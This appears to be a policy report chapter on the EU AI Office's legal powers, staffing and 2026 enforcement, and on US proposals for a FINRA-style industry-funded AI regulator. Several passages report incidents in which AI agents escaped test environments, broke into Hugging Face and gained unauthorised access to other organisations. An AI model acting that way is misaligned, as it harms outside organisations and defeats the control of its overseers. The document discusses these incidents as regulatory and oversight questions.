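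## The European AI Office: legal powers and the staff to use them

The EU's AI Office has legal power over AI developers but relatively few staff, whereas Britain's AI institute has money and staff but no such authority. The Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers and order them to withdraw a model from the European market. The unit that oversees the most advanced models has about 40 people.

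### Who supervises what

The AI Act regulates AI models separately from the systems that companies build on them, such as chatbots or programs that rank job applicants. Under Article 88, the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models. Each member state appoints market surveillance authorities, which supervise most systems, investigate breaches and impose penalties. A European AI Board, with one representative from each member state, advises the Commission and the national authorities and tries to keep their work consistent.

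This division is harder to apply when one company builds a high-risk system, such as a medical diagnosis tool, on another company's model. The national authority then supervises the tool and the AI Office supervises the model. The Act requires them to cooperate, but *Building a centralised national AI authority*, an early 2026 policy brief from the think tank interface, found no clear guidance on how they would run a joint investigation.

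The Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in 2026, moved more supervision to the AI Office in Brussels. The office already had some powers over AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it now has exclusive competence over those systems and also oversees AI built into the very large platforms and search engines regulated under the EU's Digital Services Act. If a developer builds a chatbot on its own model, one office therefore supervises both. This avoids the inconsistency the EU had in bank supervision, but it gives a small office more work.

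The Omnibus also delayed the rules for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for most and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the Commission's powers over model developers took effect on schedule. The supervision of models will therefore be the Act's main test until the end of 2027.

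### From a request for information to a recall

Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, must also test their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. The Act presumes systemic risk if training the model took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These extra duties also apply to models published under an open licence.

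The duties began on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

Article 91 lets the Commission require a developer to hand over documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must give its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission can also interview company staff during an investigation, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026).

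If the answers are not enough, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. For this, it can demand access to the model, including its source code. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its Scientific Panel, a group of 60 outside experts.

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to fulfil its duties, or to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before requiring any of these, the Commission may negotiate with the developer and make any commitments the developer offers legally binding.

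Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The grounds are breaching its duties, refusing to provide information, denying access to a model or ignoring a measure under Article 93. The developer can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

The sequence resembles the pyramid that Ayres and Braithwaite recommend, with several steps between a letter and a recall. The maximum fine is large but may not be enough to deter violations. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. If delaying a release by some months would cost it €300 million, the deterrence condition requires at least a 20 per cent chance of the maximum fine. Basing the maximum on the previous year's turnover also weakens the penalty for fast-growing companies such as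 AI developers. If a company's sales triple in a year, the maximum is only 1 per cent of its current sales. A new developer with billions from investors but hardly any revenue could be fined no more than €15 million.

An order to stop selling a system may be a stronger threat than a fine. Edwin Weijdema of the data protection company Veeam, quoted in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), thinks that having to stop using a system until it complies could hurt a company more than a fine. But the Act does not require approval before a model is released, so a dangerous model may already be in use when the Commission orders its withdrawal. A developer can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, but if it has published the weights, neither it nor the Commission can recall the copies other people have.

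### How the voluntary Code gains weight

The Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but does not specify which tests to run. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the EU published on 10 July 2025, provides much of the detail. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is only for developers of models with systemic risk, who write their own framework for managing the risks, follow it, and report to the AI Office on each new model.

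Signing the Code is voluntary. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, but Meta refused to sign.

The Code has more influence than most voluntary documents because the Commission, which enforces the Act, accepts it as a way to show compliance. A developer that does not sign has the same legal duties and must convince the AI Office that its own approach is adequate. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects either signing the Code or "complying with its three chapters another way". The Commission also considers commitments under the Code when it sets a fine. Signing is therefore usually easier for a company that intends to comply anyway.

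This comes close to Ayres and Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation. But a developer could write an undemanding framework and follow it perfectly, so the AI Office needs staff who can recognize a weak framework.

Harmonised standards would reduce that burden. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, and a company that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. The standards for high-risk systems were late. In September 2025 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, opposed delaying the Act but stressed that the standards had to be ready (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*). Two months later the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules until standards were available, with the two dates in 2027 and 2028 as final limits. The European Parliament's draft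 report proposed fixed dates instead, and the adopted Omnibus uses them. If the standards are late again, companies may have to comply without them.

For models, the Code serves as a substitute until a harmonised standard exists, but it does not carry the same legal presumption. A developer that follows the Code can still disagree with the AI Office about whether its tests were thorough enough, and outside evaluation is one likely subject of dispute. Virkkunen said that the AI Office had sent developers guidance on how to conduct outside evaluation along with its requests for information, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Such guidance makes it harder for a developer to claim later that it did not know what the AI Office wanted.

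### About 40 people for about ten leading developers

In June 2026 Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including more than 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Press counts of the unit from late July were slightly lower, at 36 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*) and 37 (tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*). AP reported at about the same time that the Commission was adding 38 people, but that figure is so close to the other counts that it may refer to the existing unit.

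Only one other unit in the AI Office, for regulation and compliance, has a large part in enforcement. The rest of the office works on areas such as research policy and support for European AI companies. The two enforcement units together have 71 people and expect about 40 more posts during 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. If the Commission fills all the posts and nobody leaves, the units will have about 111 people.

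That would still be fewer than several outsiders think necessary. The European lawmaker Axel Voss argued in December 2024 that the two units should have at least 200 people. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Both estimates predate any enforcement by the AI Office, so it would be fair to ask what the first 71 people can do before deciding on the total.

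Virkkunen said the first safety questions went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, and questions about copyright and training data went to about 20. The safety unit therefore has roughly four people for each leading developer. That might be enough to read reports and ask good questions, but it would not be enough to test every important release, since a developer may release several models a year and the same staff also have to follow up incidents and write guidance.

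Hiring has been slow. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* attributes much of the difficulty in competing with AI companies for staff to the EU's rigid pay scales. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that at least two staff had moved to the British institute that year. It put the AI Office's funding at €46.5 million, less than half the £100 million the British institute started with. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, while it was preparing for enforcement. Its new head, Matthieu Delescluse, has long experience at the Commission and a doctorate in neuroscience, but had not worked on AI safety before.

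The Commission can also hire outsiders to evaluate models. Lawfare judges that the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess the most advanced models is even smaller than the AI Office's staff. Some of these evaluators also work for developers. For example, the testing company Irregular ran the evaluations in which a configuration error gave Anthropic's models real internet access, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, and the Commission is building its own secure test environments (etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026)). These steps should make the Commission less dependent on developers' results, but it will still need people to run the tests.

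A small staff also has to choose which risks to examine. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, warned in August that the Commission should not spend all its enforcement resources on hacking and loss of control. Her concern is reasonable, because the Act also covers harms such as manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. But after what happened that summer, the AI Office had good reason to begin with hacking and loss of control.

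### Enforcement from August to December 2026

During the first year of the new duties, the AI Office held what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with developers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, though Mondaq gives the date as 29 August. The safety questions covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor a model after release. The copyright questions went to companies that had not published the required training data summaries. Some recipients were Chinese.

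Events in July made the safety questions more urgent. Agents run by OpenAI escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

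*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. On 6 November it sent both companies more questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. The Commission received their replies on 24 November. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies, and it had not fined anyone.

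The lack of fines after four months reveals little about whether the powers work. A careful regulator would collect evidence first, since a fine imposed in a hurry would be more likely to fail in court. From the lack of fines alone, outsiders can't tell whether developers are complying or the AI Office lacks the people to prove that they aren't. Voss already thinks enforcement is "not on the level" he would like, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). It would be more worrying if the AI Office still had not completed an evaluation of its own after a year or two, because evaluations need expert staff more than any other step.

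The requests give some early evidence about the Commission's access to information. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. A duty to monitor agents could fix that, whereas a fine for late reporting cannot.

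The AI Office has opened an anonymous channel for whistleblowers, which may help it learn of incidents that companies hide. Companies that build on a model can complain about its developer through another channel. The general complaints tool does not cover the duties of model developers, so members of the public cannot use it to report a model they suspect is unsafe.

The Commission moved more slowly than the American government, which got Anthropic to switch off two models almost at once. More than four months after the Hugging Face attack, the Commission was still reading replies. But OpenAI and Anthropic know which law the Commission is applying and can challenge its decisions in court. The Commission could probably act faster if a model already on the European market were causing serious harm, although it has not yet had to do so.

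### Whether the Act covers an escape during testing

The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the summer's incidents, since they happened during tests. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could supervise a model after release but do little about a more capable one that attacked other companies from inside a developer's laboratory.

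The Commission's case would rest on Article 55, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks from a model's development, as well as its release and use. This duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt. Virkkunen has said the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

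Whether the exemption protects a developer may depend on the model. If a version already on sale in the EU was involved in the Hugging Face attack, the developer had duties for that model, and the exemption is harder to invoke. One of the models involved was OpenAI's flagship, Sol, according to Stan. The Commission has declined to say which versions are available in the EU. The exemption is a stronger defence for a model that the developer has never released, and only a court can settle how far it goes. Until a court rules, the Commission has good reason to demand information, but a fine would be risky.

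### Poland's scaled-back authority

National authorities have also had trouble with money and staff. By early 2026, only nine of the 27 member states had officially designated their authorities, and ten more had proposed which bodies to use. Of these 19 countries, 17 divided the work among existing regulators, with as many as 14 regulators in France. Poland instead planned a single new body, the Commission for the Development and Safety of Artificial Intelligence, to supervise every AI system that the Act leaves to national authorities.

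Poland's digital ministry first proposed an independent authority with its own bureau. Its September 2025 plan provided 448 million złoty (about €105 million) over ten years and 100 staff by 2027. The ministry argued that Poland had too few AI specialists for each regulator to build its own team, and that the regulators would compete for the same people.

The finance ministry objected that the Act did not require a new agency. It suggested a unit inside the digital ministry, and later one inside the telecoms regulator. The digital ministry then drafted two versions of the law, and the government chose the cheaper one. In the draft of late February 2026, not yet before parliament, the new body would still make the decisions, but the ministry would provide its staff. The ten-year budget fell by 38 per cent to about 278 million złoty, and the planned staff for 2027 to 70.

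The cuts may be less damaging than they look, because Poland would still have one of the larger national teams. Spain's AI agency had about 30 staff in mid-2025. The chair's loss of control over staff is probably worse. An earlier draft gave the authority's chair exclusive power over personnel in the unit that serves it, but by late February the draft gave this power to the ministry's director general, who would only have to cooperate with the chair. The law would guarantee that ministry employees act independently when they work for the authority, but an employee investigating a project the ministry supports would still depend on that ministry for promotion.

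A single authority also has to understand banks, hospitals and schools. When Norway used the same examiners for banks and insurers, it lost more in specialist knowledge than it gained in consistency, according to research on financial supervision cited by interface. Poland's answer is to give the existing regulators for competition, finance, broadcasting and telecoms seats on the new body. This brings in their knowledge but does not supply the engineers that the finance ministry was reluctant to pay for.

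### Legal weight and trade pressure

The AI Office has no separate legal status. It is part of the European Commission's directorate for digital policy, which also promotes European AI. The commissioners approve the Office's most important decisions, and they also have to consider trade, defence and relations with the United States.

President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and most of the leading developers are American. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, fears that the Trump administration will treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests. According to New York Times reporting that Uuk summarizes, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues had not decided by late September whether to increase regulation, partly because of the possible economic and geopolitical harm. Virkkunen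 wants Europe to develop its own models faster so that it depends less on American and Chinese ones. Even a fine on OpenAI that the evidence justified could therefore look like help for its European rivals.

An independent agency would have fewer of these conflicts, but under the Meroni doctrine it would be hard to give it the Commission's discretion over general-purpose models. The Commission can decide for itself that a risk is serious enough to justify a recall. It also has lawyers with long experience of cases against large technology companies, and it controls access to a market that few developers would want to leave. Moving the AI Office out of the Commission would not remove the trade pressure, because the United States could still retaliate against European exports and European governments would pass the complaint on.

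The Scientific Panel adds some independence. Its members serve in a personal capacity, and their alerts can prompt the Commission to evaluate a model. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on the loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. But member states insisted on national quotas when the Commission set up the panel. Each country has at least one expert if a suitable candidate applies, and 80 per cent of members must come from the EU or four associated countries. Kai Zenner, an adviser to Voss, objected in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025) that the field is too young for every small country to have someone with the right experience.

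The Commission is probably the better body to hold the power to fine and recall, provided it is willing to use that power. In July 2026 it fined Google €890 million under another digital law, despite American objections. The case against OpenAI and Anthropic would be harder because the research exemption gives the companies a serious defence. It also gives the commissioners a respectable reason to drop the case if trade relations get worse.

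## FINRA and the plan for an industry-funded AI regulator

The European AI Office had its legal powers before it had enough staff to use them. Several leaders of AI companies want the United States to have a private regulator instead, which the industry would pay for and the government would supervise. Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, non-profit organisation that regulates American stockbrokers and fines and expels its members.

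### Why brokers have to obey FINRA

A firm that trades securities for the public must register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees financial markets. It must also belong to a registered association of brokers, and FINRA is the only one for ordinary brokers. A firm that FINRA expels can therefore no longer do business with the public.

FINRA's other powers depend on its power to suspend or bar firms and people from the industry. It cannot issue subpoenas, but it can demand documents and testimony from its members and bar people who refuse. In 2011 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA cannot sue to collect its fines. Members pay anyway, because FINRA can suspend those that don't. People who have already left the industry have much less reason to pay.

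The SEC supervises FINRA much as the federal energy commission supervises NERC, the electricity reliability body. FINRA files its proposed rules with the SEC, which publishes them for comment and approves those that are consistent with securities law. The SEC can rewrite FINRA's rules itself, which the energy commission cannot do with NERC's standards. The SEC also inspects FINRA, and a firm or broker can ask it to review any penalty FINRA imposes.

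Members' fees pay for nearly all of FINRA's work. FINRA takes in well over $1 billion a year and has more than 4,000 staff for some 3,200 member firms. Fines bring in far less, about $88 million in 2023, and FINRA's policy is to keep them out of its operating budget. Annual fines vary a lot, from about $174 million in 2016 to about $40 million in 2019. FINRA expelled 24 firms in 2016 but now usually expels only a handful a year.

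FINRA's largest fine was $57 million, which the trading app Robinhood paid in 2021 for service failures and for giving customers misleading information. The fine was about 6 per cent of Robinhood's revenue in the previous year. A large firm can afford a fine of that size but could not survive expulsion from FINRA.

FINRA has missed serious fraud. Its own 2009 review found that it had received repeated warnings about the financier Allen Stanford, whose fraud cost investors about $7 billion. The SEC had also suspected Stanford for years before it stopped him, so industry funding may not be to blame. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) found that 7 per cent of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that they were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. This suggests that FINRA leaves many risky people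 in the industry, although they could be counted only because FINRA publishes brokers' records.

### The case against Alpine Securities

A FINRA case usually starts with an examination, a customer complaint or a tip. If examiners find a serious violation, they refer it to the enforcement department, which can offer the firm a settlement or file a formal complaint. Most firms settle, but Alpine Securities, a small brokerage in Salt Lake City, did not.

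In August 2019 FINRA accused Alpine of misusing its customers' money and securities. Among other things, the firm had raised its account fee from $100 a year to $5,000 a month. A hearing panel, which normally consists of a FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry, ruled against Alpine in March 2022. The panel expelled the firm and ordered it to repay customers about $2.3 million and stop the practices at once.

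Alpine appealed to FINRA's internal appeals council, which put the expulsion on hold but left the order to stop in force. A firm that loses there can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal appeals court. In April 2023 FINRA accused Alpine of breaking the order thousands of times and started a faster procedure to expel it. By then Alpine had sued FINRA, arguing that the whole arrangement was unconstitutional, and in July an appeals court halted the faster procedure while it considered the argument.

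Alpine was still in business nearly four years after the complaint. A fair hearing required some of that time. But an AI developer could release many models in four years, so FINRA's order to stop, which applies during an appeal, is the part of its procedure most worth copying.

### The nuclear operators' institute

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is also private and industry-funded, but it cannot fine anyone. American nuclear plant operators founded it in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and all of them joined. They feared that another accident anywhere would turn the public against all of them.

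INPO sends a team of experts, including staff from other operators, to inspect each plant about every two years. The team watches people work for about two weeks, and INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. INPO does not publish the ratings, but it has presented them at an annual meeting of the industry's chief executives. The head of a badly rated company therefore had to sit among peers who knew that his plant endangered their business. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's study of INPO, describes this.

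A poor rating can also cost an operator money, because the operators' mutual insurer has used the ratings in setting premiums. The insurer also requires INPO membership. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, backs up both forms of pressure with its power to fine an operator or shut down a plant.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO relied on the NRC. INPO had criticised the plant for years, but its owner, the Philadelphia Electric Company, did not fix the problems. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. After the shutdown, INPO had much more influence. It called the company's recovery plan inadequate, and early in 1988 its president told the company's directors that the plant was an embarrassment to the industry. The company's president resigned and its chief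 executive retired. The NRC fined the company $1.25 million that year, and the reactors restarted in 1989.

Peer pressure alone had failed for several years at Peach Bottom. It may have worked at other plants, where managers fixed problems before the NRC had to act, but such successes are hard to observe. INPO still added to the NRC's order, because it could tell the directors, as an organization of fellow operators, that their senior management was at fault.

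American nuclear plants have improved greatly since then. They produced about 56 per cent of their full-power output in 1980 and have produced about 90 per cent since the early 2000s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience and some poor plants closed. Ownership also changed, and Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, associate deregulation and mergers with a 10 per cent improvement in operating performance. These figures measure output more directly than safety. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid, damage that neither INPO nor the NRC had caught.

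AI developers have some of the nuclear operators' reasons to police one another, because one company's accident could bring regulation on all of them. But most electricity companies in the 1980s were local monopolies, so they could show one another how they had fixed safety problems without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers, so they have more reason to keep such knowledge to themselves and to use a rival's bad rating against it.

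### The Hassabis proposal

Demis Hassabis published his plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July 2026, when he ran Google DeepMind. He stepped down from running Google's AI work in August and is now DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). He proposes a standards body that would be a "federally overseen public-private partnership or self-regulatory organisation", with a board that includes independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

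The body would choose benchmarks and update them regularly. Any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model, whatever its country of origin and whether or not its developer published the weights. Models from start-ups and universities that fell below the thresholds would be exempt. At first, developers would voluntarily share their frontier models with the body for up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories to test the models for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

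Hassabis also wants the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger becomes serious enough. He expects most of the body's funding to come from industry, because it would need first-rate researchers and a lot of computing power.

The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan within a day or so, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. In June, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had argued for a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, with the legal power to block unsafe models. Amodei and Demis Hassabis would both give someone the power to stop a release, but Amodei would give it to the government from the start. Hassabis told Axios, in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), that AI regulation needs a more "systematic" approach. The export controls that had shut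 down two Anthropic models a month earlier are a good reason to adopt such an approach.

### The Treasury's version and the companies' own

Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar one, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. Under that plan, an independent AI regulator would report to the SEC, as FINRA does. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan, but Trump had not yet reviewed it. The report, carried by Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), says it was unclear how the regulator would be funded, which tests it would use and what the SEC would do. The SEC protects investors, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had yet sold shares to the public.

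The administration circulated a draft executive order to create the body, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Hess (2026) wrote in *US still pinning down AI approach as plans for self-regulating body reportedly stall* that the draft had reportedly made no further progress by 28 August. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* cites unnamed sources who say that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk stalled one version by taking their concerns to Trump. Musk had called Hassabis's framework a good starting point for discussion in July, so company leaders can evidently support a regulator in general and still object to a specific draft.

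OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea. The following week, The Information reported that the three companies planned to launch it without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). It would reportedly set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors, but nobody has said how it would enforce the standards.

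The plan therefore no longer includes what makes FINRA's rules binding. A developer could refuse to join the new body, or leave it, and still legally sell models. The government might still give the body legal powers. Jay Clayton, who leads the federal AI task force, oversaw FINRA when he chaired the SEC. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that Clayton will probably let the six signatories of the White House accord set up a self-regulatory body. Nguyen also expects the task force to consider whether the body needs legal backing. The task force's recommendations are due in February 2027.

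### Money from the companies it judges

Industry funding is attractive because the government has provided so little. IFP thinks the American AI testing centre needs $84 million a year. Six large developers could cover that by paying $14 million each, a trivial expense for most of them. A private body could also pay researchers more than the federal pay scale allows and begin hiring without waiting for Congress. Developers already employ most of the people who know how to test these models and could lend some immediately.

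The usual objection is that the body would go easy on the companies that pay it. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, Council on Foreign Relations) compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies that issued securities also paid the agencies that rated them. A bank that disliked one agency's rating could take its business to another, and the agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later collapsed.

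FINRA's funding carries less of this risk, because brokers have to pay its fees and cannot choose another regulator. Its board also has more public members than industry members, though Nguyen and colleagues warn that public members can develop conflicts of interest too. A voluntary AI body would be in a weaker position. If it criticised a model just before an important release, the developer could stop paying, and the body might have to lay off some of the staff who found the problem.

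Nguyen and colleagues propose separating three kinds of work. Only funders outside the industry would pay for writing the standards. Companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that already runs AI benchmarks. Institutions with a public purpose, such as the research institute RAND together with a civil rights group, would evaluate the models. Developers would also sign multi-year agreements tying their payments to access to their models, including unreleased ones, so that they could not quietly withdraw the money or the access.

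Funding the standards without industry money looks practical, because writing them costs much less than testing models. Some conflicts would remain, because the evaluators would probably still depend on developers' payments, and a researcher on loan from a developer will expect to return there. Nguyen and colleagues therefore want stable careers in evaluation, scholarships in exchange for service, and rules on conflicts of interest. The careers and scholarships would take years to produce enough experts. Until then, the choice is probably between borrowing experts and having too few, and borrowing seems better as long as the experts do not judge their own employers' models.

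### Very few members

FINRA loses little income when it expels a small broker, but an AI regulator funded equally by six developers would lose a sixth of its income by expelling one. Its disciplinary panels would also be awkward to fill. FINRA can choose panel members from thousands of firms, many of which do not compete with the accused, but someone from a leading AI developer would be judging a direct rival. A harsh decision would look like an attempt to hurt a competitor, and a lenient one might look like a favour that the member hoped to get back.

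Members could also write rules that keep new companies out. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Gomez has a commercial interest in saying so, but Bessent shares part of the concern. He told a House committee in September that letting large developers capture their regulator would stop innovation. FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* reports that he also opposed protecting developers from lawsuits. If Congress left the companies open to lawsuits, they would have to pay for some of the harm that a weak standard allowed.

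Exempting models below the frontier thresholds helps small companies, but it doesn't protect a new company whose models reach those thresholds. In the Council on Foreign Relations article, Nguyen suggests a second category of members, including government laboratories, public interest groups, and banks and health care companies that use advanced AI. These members would advise on standards and could complain publicly, or to a government overseer, if the developers ignored them. The earlier proposal by Nguyen and colleagues would also reserve seats for allied governments, which are unlikely to accept verdicts from a purely American industry body. Such advice and complaints would make a bad rule more embarrassing to adopt, but they would not give outsiders a majority. FINRA's example suggests that most board members should come from outside the industry.

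### Secret findings and unreliable tests

FINRA publishes its disciplinary decisions so that other brokers can learn from them, but an AI body could not publish cyberattack instructions that a model produced during a test. Nguyen and colleagues note that tests of AI models would soon produce national security secrets, which no FINRA examination has ever done. They add that a private body with early access to every leading model would be one of the most valuable espionage targets in the world.

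Under the plan, the rules on secrecy would be in place before the first secret finding. The public would see a rating, the developer would also see the detailed findings, and only people with security clearance would see the most dangerous material. A small group of intelligence officials could tell the testers about threats without writing the tests. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*, makes a similar distinction between public and secret information in the government's own reviews. The government has long published the encryption strength or computing performance at which export rules apply, while keeping its assessment methods secret. Developers can then work out whether a rule covers them without learning how to beat the test.

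Enforcement may still be effective if some findings are kept from the public. INPO never published its plant ratings, but operators, the insurer and federal inspectors could learn its findings and act on them. Similarly, an AI regulator would show its full findings to a federal agency that can stop a release. If only the developer and the testers saw them, an unfavourable result might not lead to any action.

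The tests themselves are harder to fix. Nguyen and colleagues say there is no settled science of testing these models. Models soon reach the top score on a benchmark, which then no longer separates safe models from dangerous ones. Evaluators often do not report how uncertain their results are, and a developer may change a model after the test. Hassabis would update the tests perhaps every three months and eventually have the body write its own, which developers could not see in advance. Keeping the tests secret would make it harder to train a model to pass them, but they could still measure the wrong thing.

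Nguyen and colleagues would rather certify a developer's procedures and continuous monitoring than a model's score on one day. They would also have the body describe its early results as provisional. This is honest, but it is hard to reconcile with a rule that models must pass. A provisional result may justify another week of testing, but a developer that lost $100 million because of a failed test would challenge the test in court. A developer with excellent procedures could also still produce a dangerous model. A mandatory system would probably need requirements for both procedures and test results, with the power to block a release reserved for the few dangers that testers can demonstrate directly, such as a model breaking into a well-defended network.

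### When voluntary becomes mandatory

Hassabis says that formal requirements could follow quickly once the tests prove "effective and robust", but he does not say who would decide that. If the developers had a large say, each would have a reason to judge the tests unready, especially before a major release. The framework also depends at first on prestige. Hassabis argues that developers will want their models to count as frontier models, but this would change once the label brought a compulsory test. A company might then prefer a model that scored slightly below the benchmark threshold and sold just as well.

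FINRA's history suggests that the change from voluntary to compulsory membership could be slow. Its predecessor registered under a 1938 law that left membership optional, and Congress did not make it compulsory for nearly all brokers until 1983. In the meantime, brokers had a strong commercial reason to join, because members could trade with one another at discounts that they had to deny to outsiders. A voluntary AI body would need a similar incentive, because without one the developers whose models most need testing would be the most likely to stay out. For example, insurers could charge non-members more, or the government could buy AI only from members.

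Congress would probably have to make the tests compulsory. A statute requires brokers to join FINRA, and an executive order cannot easily impose such a duty on private companies. A law could end the voluntary period on a set date unless the supervising agency finds that the tests do not work. Developers would then have a reason to help improve the tests, since they would soon have to pass them.

TechCentral points out that Hassabis does not explain how an American body would get Chinese developers to submit their models. A compulsory system could stop them from selling an untested model to American companies, but it could not stop people from downloading one whose weights were already public.

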